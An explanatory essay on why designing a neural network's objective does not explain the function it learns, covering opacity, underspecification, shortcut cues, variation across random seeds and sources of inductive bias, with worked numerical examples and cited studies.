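# Why designing an AI system's objective does not explain how it maps inputs to outputs

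## What do designers specify, and what is left unexplained?

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a great many adjustable numbers to turn an input (such as a photograph or a stretch of text) into an output (such as a label or a guess at the next word). People choose what to score the network on, collect examples, and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the score, rather than setting the numbers themselves. The resulting network often works very well, but the people who built it usually cannot explain how. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The underlying research paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), states that "we still understand very little"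 about how neural networks such as large language models work.

A developer has the exact value of every parameter in a network and can run it as often as they like. Whether anything is left to explain depends on what "explain" means, and people use the word for several different things.

### From an objective to a function

The basic part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple curve, the activation function. Its output feeds neurons in the next layer. Designers choose the architecture, which consists of the number of neurons, their connections and their activation functions. Training sets the parameters, which are the weights and biases, often called just "the weights". Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine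 Learning* that an architecture by itself defines a set of functions, one for each way of filling in the parameters. Training picks one function from that set.

It does the picking by means of an objective, or loss function: a number, computed from the network's outputs on the training data, that training works to reduce. (Some training uses a reward, a number to increase.) Take a language model, a network that receives some text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the training text contains "36 + 59 = 95", the model has received everything up to the equals sign, and it gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.25. Treat "95" as a single token. The usual loss for this one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token and ln is the natural logarithm:

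−ln 0.25 = 1.39

Had the model given "95" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69. At 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at complete certainty zero. The objective for the whole training set is the average over all N predictions, with w standing for all the parameters at once:

L(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln p_w(correct token, given the text before it)

The standard way to lower L is gradient descent. For each weight, a computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little and every other weight stayed put. Then it moves the weight a step downhill:

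new w_i = old w_i − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to w_i)

Designers also choose the step size ε, called the learning rate. A toy model with one weight, w, and two possible tokens might give the correct token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If that probability starts at 0.25, w is −1.10 and the slope of the loss is −0.75. With ε = 1, one step moves w to −0.35, which raises the probability to 0.41 and lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.88. A second step brings the probability to 0.56 and the loss to 0.58. Training a large model repeats this process with billions of weights, usually calculating the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

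After training, developers test the network on examples they kept out of the training data. If it does well, they normally accept it and use it. If it does badly, Stein and Raidl note, developers change settings such as the learning rate or the architecture and train again.

The training distribution is the kinds of input that the training examples are drawn from, along with how often each kind occurs. The learned function is the complete mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes. It covers inputs that were not in the training data, because once the weights are set, the network returns some output for every input in the right format, including sums nobody has written down, misspelt questions and gibberish.

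The loss, −ln p, depends only on the probability p that the model gives the correct token, not on how the model does the arithmetic. A model could raise its probability for "95" from 0.25 to 0.5 by memorising the line, by adding the way children learn to at school, or by some method no school teaches, and the loss would be 0.69 in every case. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines this sum in Claude, the company's language model, and reports that Claude combines a rough estimate of the total with a separate, exact calculation of the last digit. Nobody at Anthropic programmed that method in. The company's researchers write that such strategies "arrive inscrutable" to the people who train the model.

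### Three senses of "explain"

A small example network has two inputs, a and b, and two neurons. One neuron computes a − b and the other computes b − a. Each passes on its result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the values the neurons pass on. If a is 3 and b is 5, the first neuron computes −2 and passes on 0, the second computes 2 and passes it on, and the output is 2.

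Explaining how this network maps inputs to outputs could mean reproducing the calculation from its weights, which is always possible in principle because a computer does it every time the network runs. It could mean describing what the function does over all its inputs, which is to return the distance between any two numbers. Or it could mean identifying the patterns and mechanisms that produce the outputs. Here one neuron handles the cases where a is larger and the other handles the cases where b is larger. If a and b are yesterday's and today's temperatures, the output gives the size of the change but not whether it got warmer or colder. A network that subtracted, squared and took the square root would compute the same function by a different mechanism.

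Anyone who can reproduce the calculation of a model with four weights will soon see what function it computes and how, but only because the model is so small. In a language model, each run of the calculation gives the output for one input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different inputs that are just ten tokens long, so nobody will arrive at a description of the function by collecting runs. The record of a single run also reveals little about the mechanism. It consists of billions of multiplications and additions, each clear on its own, but it doesn't identify which of them carry out a step such as adding the units digits.

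In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) grants that someone with an image classifier's weights could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict the label, at least for smaller networks. She argues that this person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network might classify it differently.

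She argues partly against a suggestion by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who writes on computer simulation, that a computation would become transparent if one slowed it down until a human could examine every step. She replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human life, and that even someone who finished might not understand how the steps work together. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter test, that a human be able to step through a prediction in reasonable time. This solves the lifespan problem, but the test still covers only one path from one input to one output. A program might have a single easy path, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, and someone who followed it would learn nothing about the rest of the program.

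Physicists who use networks to study nature make similar distinctions. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) separates functional interpretation, which concerns the whole function from input to output, from mechanistic interpretation, which concerns how the mathematical operations learn and express a solution. It also separates local interpretation (which parts of one input affected its output) from global interpretation (which features matter in general). The paper accepts that a network "explains" its output simply by computing it faithfully, but adds that a person must be able to interpret the computation to understand the decision.

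We can have part of one kind of explanation and none of another. LIME, for example, fits a much simpler formula to an unreadable classifier's predictions around one particular case. For a medical system, it might give "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for a diagnosis of flu. Creel regards this as a real gain, since a doctor can check the list and may spot an absurd correlation in it. But the list describes the function only for cases similar to this patient's, and the network reaches its diagnosis by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, not by using such a list.

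### Prediction opacity and learning opacity

Most of the difficulty is with the third sense of "explain", which concerns patterns and mechanisms. Stein and Raidl distinguish two easily confused gaps in knowledge. Prediction opacity means not knowing which patterns the learned function relies on, while learning opacity means not understanding how the training process arrived at that function.

Creel discusses a 2015 case in which Google researchers wanted to know what their image classifier was responding to when it recognised dumbbells. They started with a picture of white noise and altered it repeatedly, each time keeping the change that the network rated as more like a dumbbell. The finished pictures showed dumbbells along with the forearms and biceps lifting them. An arm in a photograph evidently raised the probability that the network gave to "dumbbell", and Creel thinks it unlikely that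 the engineers would have discovered this from the network's successes alone. This was a case of prediction opacity, because the researchers could look up every weight in the network but had not known that arms affected its predictions.

The researchers treated the arms as a mistake and guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without one. That guess is about learning: it concerns how the pattern got in. (Whether it was a mistake at all is less obvious than they assumed. Creel observes that people make dumbbells in order to lift them, so a lifting arm is not a silly thing to associate with the concept.)

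Researchers have the update rule, the starting weights, the data and the code, so they can replay the training of a billion-weight model just as one can replay the one-weight example above, apart from some rounding. Stein and Raidl accept that this is a complete representation of the process. Learning opacity remains, they argue, because experts cannot foresee even in rough outline what a given way of choosing the starting weights, or a given order of the data, will do before they try it. They attribute this difficulty to the complex dynamics of training. Researchers can therefore reproduce the calculation that produced the network without understanding it, as they can with the network's own calculations.

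Their definition of learning opacity is deliberately loose. It covers both fine detail, such as the path of an individual weight, and coarse behaviour, such as how quickly training settles down, and it leaves open what counts as understanding. This makes the term easy to apply, but the definition gives no point at which learning opacity would be over. They also expect that progress on learning opacity will most likely help with prediction opacity, since training directly produces the learned function. This is plausible, though the dumbbell case suggests that prediction opacity can also be reduced on its own, because the researchers found out about the arms without studying the training process.

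### What remains when an expert has full access

"Opaque" also has more ordinary meanings, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). A company or a state may keep its system secret. The person looking at the system may lack the training to read code. Or the system may remain opaque even to an expert with full access, because the optimisation works over a huge number of dimensions at once and its results do not correspond to the concepts people reason with. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses lack of training, but the expert would still have the third problem if a company published its weights, data and code.

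Creel considers only the opacity that troubles experts, and divides it according to what the expert does not know. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Having one does not guarantee the others. Cosmologists who knew which quantity they wanted to compute found coding errors in their software only when they compared two standard packages that were supposed to give the same answer. Researchers running a balloon experiment would not learn from the algorithm or the code that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in their data.

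She refines the scheme for neural networks by distinguishing at least two algorithms in a machine-learning system, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. Developers know the learning algorithm because they wrote it. They also know, in a limited sense, how the code carries out the learned algorithm, since they can trace every neuron. But they lack functional transparency about the learned algorithm, and a wiring diagram does not provide it when the parts are so small, simple and numerous. This is consistent with Stein and Raidl, who call the learning process itself opaque, because developers can know the update rule without knowing what billions of weights will do under it.

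For some purposes, people don't need to know how a system maps inputs to outputs. A company chooses what its system is for, tests it and decides to release it, and a court can hold the company responsible for those choices without learning what any neuron does. In such cases, the stated purpose and the record of inputs and outcomes may be enough of an explanation. They are not enough when someone needs to know how the system will respond to an input unlike any in the record.

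Designers write the objective, hold the data, and can read every weight, yet they still cannot explain how the system maps inputs to outputs. If the objective does not determine which function the system learns, something else must, because training ends with one particular function. It is then an open question what determines the function, and whether anyone understands how. Another is whether outsiders can identify the function by testing the system's behaviour, or whether someone has to examine the network's internals. Even if they can name the patterns the network relies on, those patterns might exist in the world or only in the data that people happened to collect about it.

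## Why does the objective not determine the function?

The objective is an average over the training examples. An input that never occurs in the training data has no term in that average, so the network's output for it does not affect the loss. Two functions that agree on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree on every other input.

### A filter with two cues

Suppose a filter has to sort emails into phishing (1) and harmless (0) using two yes/no cues: whether the email asks for a password, and whether it contains a link. In the training data, every phishing email has both and every harmless email has neither. Four combinations of cues are possible and training covers two of them. Four functions fit perfectly:

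| Asks for password | Contains link | In training? | Password rule | Link rule | Both (AND) | Either (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The designers may have wanted the password rule, but their objective gives all four rules the same loss. The rules differ on a newsletter with a link and on a scam that asks the victim to reply with a password. An ordinary held-out test won't show which rule the filter uses, because the held-out emails come from the same collection and the two cues agree there too.

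With n yes/no cues there are 2^n possible inputs. If training fixes the right output for N distinct inputs, the other 2^n − N can each go either way, so

number of functions that fit perfectly = 2^(2^n − N)

For the filter, 2^(4 − 2) = 4 functions fit the training data. With ten cues there are 1,024 possible inputs, and if training covers 500 of them, 2^524 functions fit, or about 5 × 10^157. Each further distinct input halves the number, so a single function remains only when training has covered all 1,024.

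This count includes absurd functions, such as those that match the 500 examples and assign outputs by coin toss to all other inputs. Perhaps a real network can't compute most of them, in which case its architecture would already have narrowed the options considerably.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much an architecture limits the functions a network can learn. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so a frog might be labeled as a truck. They trained a standard type of image classifier with 1.65 million parameters on the true labels and, separately, on the random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%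 after training on the random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per image, that comes to 123,072 parameters. Because the labels can be anything, a network of this fairly small size could label every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

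The proof shows only that the bad network exists. Ordinary training produced a different one, which got most test images right. But the proof does mean that the architecture can implement terrible functions as well as good ones, and that a perfect training score doesn't distinguish between them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a textbook example of inductive underdetermination, and argues that researchers still lack a full explanation of why training so often ends at a good function.

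Designers can try to write a preference into the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for large weights. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the CIFAR-10 classifier still fitted the random labels perfectly. They also trained on the true labels without the penalty or random cropping of the images (another standard aid), and test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. The additions helped, but the network generalised well without them, so they can't be the main reason it did.

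### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

When several functions fit the objective, David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, limits how well a learning algorithm can work out the right one from the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal, which someone wants to classify as tasty or not from their temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two values, so there are eight possible bowls. After the person has tasted six of them, there are four possibilities for the remaining two, since each may be tasty or not. Any algorithm's predictions for those two bowls will both be right in one case, half right in two cases and both wrong in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%. The same is true of an algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern in the data.

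Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right to reject Wolpert's reading of his result, which is that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The average gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the unseen bowls, which amounts to assuming that the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. Learning is impossible by construction under that assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needs a reason to assume that we live in such a world and has not given one.

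There is also evidence against the assumption. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure a dataset's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Random data rarely have a short program. At most one in 512 random bit strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. Yet the researchers could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by much more than would be likely if the labels were random. They also found that even untrained language models favour simple sequences. A learner with that preference can do well on simple data.

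A weaker version of the theorem still holds despite these objections. For any algorithm that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others when several fit the data. If training gives the email filter the password rule rather than the link rule, the emails alone can't explain why, because both rules fit them equally well. The theorem doesn't show that neural networks have a bad inductive bias, and their record on ordinary tests suggests that it often isn't bad.

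### Incomplete objectives and wrong objectives

The objective in the email example is incomplete, or underspecified, because other functions tie with the intended one for the highest rank. An objective can also be wrong, or misspecified. For example, if the label in the training data matched the presence of a link in 95 emails out of 100 but the presence of a password request in only 90, the link rule would make fewer errors than the password rule, and training that worked correctly would favour the link rule.

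More data of the same kind does not help the first filter, because the rules stay tied. It makes things slightly worse for the second filter, because the password rule is then less likely to come out ahead by luck.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction but calls the effects of a wrong objective "structural" failures. One of its examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph didn't otherwise show, in which case the best possible score required using them.

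Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue, like the ink or the link, that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the designers didn't intend the system to use. A system can learn a shortcut because the objective rewards it, or because the shortcut scores as well as the intended cue and training happens to produce a system that uses it. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. In the training emails, links and password requests are equally good signs of phishing, but the designers intended the system to use password requests.

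Even a model with only two adjustable numbers can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model, whose adjustable numbers are β, the rate at which the disease spreads, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can't determine β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but the standard formula for the peak gives about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. The data came from the same model, so a badly chosen model was not the cause.

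### Repeating the training

In practice, nobody can list all the functions that would score well on a real task, but researchers can train the same network many times and change only the random seed, the number that sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the objective determined the function, the runs should behave alike on every test.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation between copies of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one. Even on the ordinary test, where the copies had nearly identical accuracy, two copies gave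 different labels to 16% of the images on average.

The year before, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had run a similar experiment on language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model from Google that was then a common starting point for other systems, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, the standard test.

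The researchers then used HANS, a test for crude habits such as assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are identical. On pairs like this, where guessing would get 50%, the runs scored from 0% to 66%. On another type of sentence, the range was 4% to 76%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same models, which found that the runs that used grammar and the runs that matched words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the weights.

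Every run did badly when the first sentence was passive. On examples like "The student was stopped by the doctor", none scored above 4% at rejecting the false conclusion that the student stopped the doctor. D'Amour and colleagues would expect a defect shared by all runs if the objective rewards the wrong cue. But a shared inductive bias could produce the same defect when the objective is merely incomplete, and these runs also all started from the same BERT. Variation between runs is good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation is much weaker evidence that the objective determines the function.

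Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a name Leo Breiman took in 2001 from Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one crime. When equally accurate models give different answers for the same case, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a measure called ambiguity, which is the share of cases on which at least two of the models disagree. McCoy and colleagues don't report ambiguity, but their figures imply it was at least 28%. Of the 9,815 examples in the standard test, all 100 runs were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. On the other 2,763, whether the answer was right depended on the run, although any two runs agreed on 93% of all the examples on average.

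Predictive multiplicity affects people whose cases a model decides. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) lists credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis among the fields where researchers have observed it. The paper also offers a way to adjust the models until they agree, without losing accuracy. A loan applicant's result would then no longer depend on the random seed used in training, but the models could still agree by relying on the same shortcut. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that developers of high-risk systems could measure predictive multiplicity to meet a duty under the EU's AI Act, which the paper interprets as requiring them to report how well a system performs for specific individuals.

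Because different models can meet the same objective equally well, we can also learn only so much from explaining one network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of equally good models, and that another training run might have produced a model that works differently inside.

### The same effect in recent language models

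In the largest of the recent experiments, Yang and Park (2026, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*) trained 278 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code number, without its coordinates. The runs differed only in random seed, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band.

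Next they fine-tuned each model on a new task: giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. On new examples of the same kind, the median run got 89% right. On examples that mixed the two regions, the best accuracy a run reached during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 runs did too poorly to count as generalising. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would hardly have helped, because only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as a random draw would give.

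These are tiny models in an artificial world, so the size of the spread may not carry over to commercial systems. Studies of real text also find differences, though they measure other things. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when language models with 300 million parameters were retrained with new seeds, the standard deviation of their losses was only about 0.008. Averaging the predictions of several runs still lowered the loss, which couldn't happen if the runs had learned the same function. For example, if one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 in one sentence and 0.2 in another, and a second model does the reverse, each has an average loss of 0.92. Averaging their predictions gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 both times and lowers the loss to 0.69.

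The seed can also affect behaviour that developers care about. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each of several models five times, using the same data and settings but different seeds. For one Llama model with a billion parameters, scores on a test of harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

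Sometimes the differences between runs are small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds, whose average scores on a range of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Their scores on a grammar test varied more, with a spread of 1.6 points. This is only slightly reassuring, because a comparison of three runs would almost certainly have missed the three of Yang and Park's 278 runs that scored 40% or more on the mixed examples. The 100 BERTs also looked interchangeable until a more suitable test showed how they differed.

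### Do more data or larger models remove the problem?

The objection that these problems are limited to small models and narrow datasets combines several claims, some better supported than others.

More data helps to choose between the candidate functions only if it includes inputs on which they give different outputs. Ten million more emails in which links and password requests always occur together would still fit the same four rules equally well. A language model's training data also can't cover all its possible inputs. A hundred trillion tokens of text contain at most 10^14 different stretches of ten tokens, of the roughly 10^47 possible. Most of the missing stretches are gibberish, but many are sensible sentences that nobody has written yet.

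Broader data can eliminate more of the candidate rules. A single harmless newsletter with a link would eliminate the link rule and the either-cue rule. A scam that asks for a password without a link would then leave only the password rule. McCoy and colleagues similarly recommend language training sets that cover more kinds of grammatical construction. But someone has to anticipate the confusion and add such examples, or the data have to include them by luck.

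Broad training data didn't guarantee success in Yang and Park's experiment either. Most runs later failed on mixed examples even though the original training data freely mixed cities from the two regions. The researchers also trained a separate set of models without any facts linking the regions, and supplied such facts only after the original training. Accuracy on mixed examples stayed at about 11% and none of 25 runs passed the threshold for generalising, so in this setting, at least, the facts came too late to produce generalisation.

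The evidence on model size is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 ResNets with 30 copies of BiT, a much larger image model first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
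| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate on every test, and two copies of it disagreed on 6% of ordinary images, compared with 16% for the ResNets. But its copies varied more than the ResNets did on three of the four hard tests, though only slightly more on motion blur. All 30 BiT copies shared the same weights from the first stage of training and differed only in fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much more they might have differed if each had started from scratch.

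*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) provides the best support for the reply in the case of language models. The researchers measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models with different seeds at successive points in training. The models first became more alike, then moved apart. Larger models later grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. But convergence was weaker for rare words and for content words such as nouns and verbs, which often carry the substance of an answer.

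*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports an older result that points the other way, from 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger version of BERT on a single task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains why theory doesn't settle whether larger models vary more. Models that make fewer errors can differ in fewer of their predictions, but models with more capacity can draw more intricate boundaries between classes, and so can differ in more ways. Repeating the whole training of a large model is expensive, so it is hard to check what happens in the largest systems.

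Even if separate training runs of the largest models on the same data turn out to produce nearly the same function, the objective wouldn't explain why. A wider network can compute every function that a narrower one of the same design can, by setting the extra weights to zero, so widening a network never removes a function that fits the training data. The explanation would have to come from the architecture, the starting weights or the way gradient descent changes them.

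## What does select the learned function, and is the selection understood?

A model with two weights shows how training can select one function when the objective allows many. The model multiplies its first input by w1 and its second by w2, and adds the results. It has a single training example, the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. The objective is the squared error, (w1 + 2w2 − 5)², which is zero for infinitely many pairs of weights, namely all those with w1 + 2w2 = 5.

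Gradient descent ends at one of the weight pairs that fit the training example, and the starting weights determine which. Because the second input is twice the first, the slope of the loss for w2 is always twice the slope for w1, so every step moves w2 twice as far as w1. With a learning rate of 0.05, weights that start at (0, 0) move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and converge to (1, 2). Weights that start at (3, 0) move to (3.2, 0.4), then to (3.3, 0.6), and converge to (3.4, 0.8). Both final models fit the training example exactly, but for the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.4.

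The steps never change 2w1 − w2, which stays at 0 on the first path and at 6 on the second. The training example fixes w1 + 2w2 and the starting weights fix 2w1 − w2, so only one pair of weights satisfies both equations.

### Sources of inductive bias

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) distinguishes a model's support from its inductive bias. The support is the range of datasets the model can represent, and the inductive bias is how probable it makes some datasets relative to others before it has seen any data. The two-weight model can still represent any pair of weights after the changes in this table, but the changes alter where training ends.

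| Change to the set-up | Final weights | Answer for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None (start at (0, 0)) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Start at (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Second input in units ten times smaller | (0.012, 0.249) | 0.012 |
| Each weight replaced by a product of two numbers | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| Optimiser moves both weights equally | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

The third row changes the input encoding. If the second input is a length entered in millimetres instead of centimetres, the example becomes (1, 20), and w2 moves twenty times as far as w1. The fourth row changes the architecture. Each of the four numbers starts at 0.1 and changes in very small steps. A product grows faster the larger it already is, so w2 becomes larger than w1 early on and the gap widens. The last row is a crude version of Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent slopes.

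With a second example, the order of the data can also matter. Suppose the answer for (1, 1) is 4, and training starts from weights (0, 0), fits each example exactly once, and then stops. If (1, 2) comes first, the model's final output for (1, 0) is 1.5. If (1, 1) comes first, it is 1.8. Continuing to alternate between the examples would bring both models to (3, 1), the only pair of weights that fits both examples, so the order matters here only because training stops early.

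Larger networks have the same sources of bias. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic with every number shown as an arbitrary symbol. People find addition easier than multiplication, but with this encoding, adding and keeping the remainder after division by 96 is the same task as multiplying non-zero numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. The same holds for subtraction and division, and the networks did need about the same amount of data for each.

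An architecture's bias is not always what its designers expect. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so they process a cat in the left corner the same way as a cat in the right. Transformers have no such constraint, yet Wilson (2025) reports in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that after training they can handle shifted images even more consistently than convolutional networks do.

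The scale of a network's output also affects what it learns. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small factor, its neurons' weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons. With a large factor, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy".

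### How far the theory extends

Theory explains the two-weight case completely because the output is linear in the weights. Let K(x′, x) be the sum of the products of matching entries in two inputs. After training on x,

answer for x′ = starting answer for x′ + (starting error on x) × K(x′, x) / K(x, x)

Here x is (1, 2) and x′ is (1, 0), so K(x′, x) is 1 and K(x, x) is 5. Starting weights of (3, 0) give an answer of 3 for both inputs, which is 2 too low for x. The final answer for x′ is 3 + 2 × 1/5 = 3.4, which we can calculate without running the training.

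The same reasoning covers some real networks. Simon and colleagues explain that when the layers are extremely wide and the starting weights have the usual scale, each weight moves so little that the output stays almost linear in the weights throughout training. The slopes of the output with respect to every weight then replace the input's entries, and K becomes the neural tangent kernel. With many examples, the formula becomes a system of linear equations, but it still gives the final function. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model comes close to this case.

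The formula fails when training changes what the neurons respond to, which researchers call feature learning. The slopes then change as the weights move, so the initial K no longer determines the result. Networks that learn features can also need far less data than the linear theory predicts. Theorists have solved several models that learn features, each under special assumptions about the data, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework has emerged.

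*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) presents a more general method, which replaces the jagged path of the weights with a smooth average path. The method accurately predicts long stretches of training. But finding the smooth path takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks on small datasets, and researchers still have to follow the path step by step to see where it leads.

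### Why do trained networks usually generalise?

Even without a formula for the final function, there may be a general reason why training usually finds a good one.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the source of the selection in how weights correspond to functions. They took a network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, drew its weights at random up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. There are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38), and the network can compute almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. But some functions came up many times, and all the frequent ones were simple, as judged by a standard compression measure of complexity.

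The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws can measure only about the first ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest of the curve is extrapolated. A larger weakness in the argument is that the frequencies come from random weights, not trained ones. The paper therefore assumes that gradient descent is roughly equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data.

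Other researchers think that gradient descent favours some solutions over others, and that this implicit bias explains the success. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from (0, 0) finds (1, 2), the solution with the smallest weights. Their squares add up to 5, compared with 12.2 for (3.4, 0.8). Networks without activation functions learn the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first, which may help to separate signal from noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys many such results and says that implicit bias is widely suspected to be key to generalisation, but that theoretical understanding is still limited.

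*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks need the implicit bias of gradient descent to generalise well, by training them without gradients. One method, guess and check, draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues report test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent, although only with little training data, since guessing soon takes too much computation. They also showed that bad solutions exist, by adding a "poisoned" term to the loss that got small networks to fit 11 training examples and fail on five test examples. They explain that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so almost any search method will find a good one.

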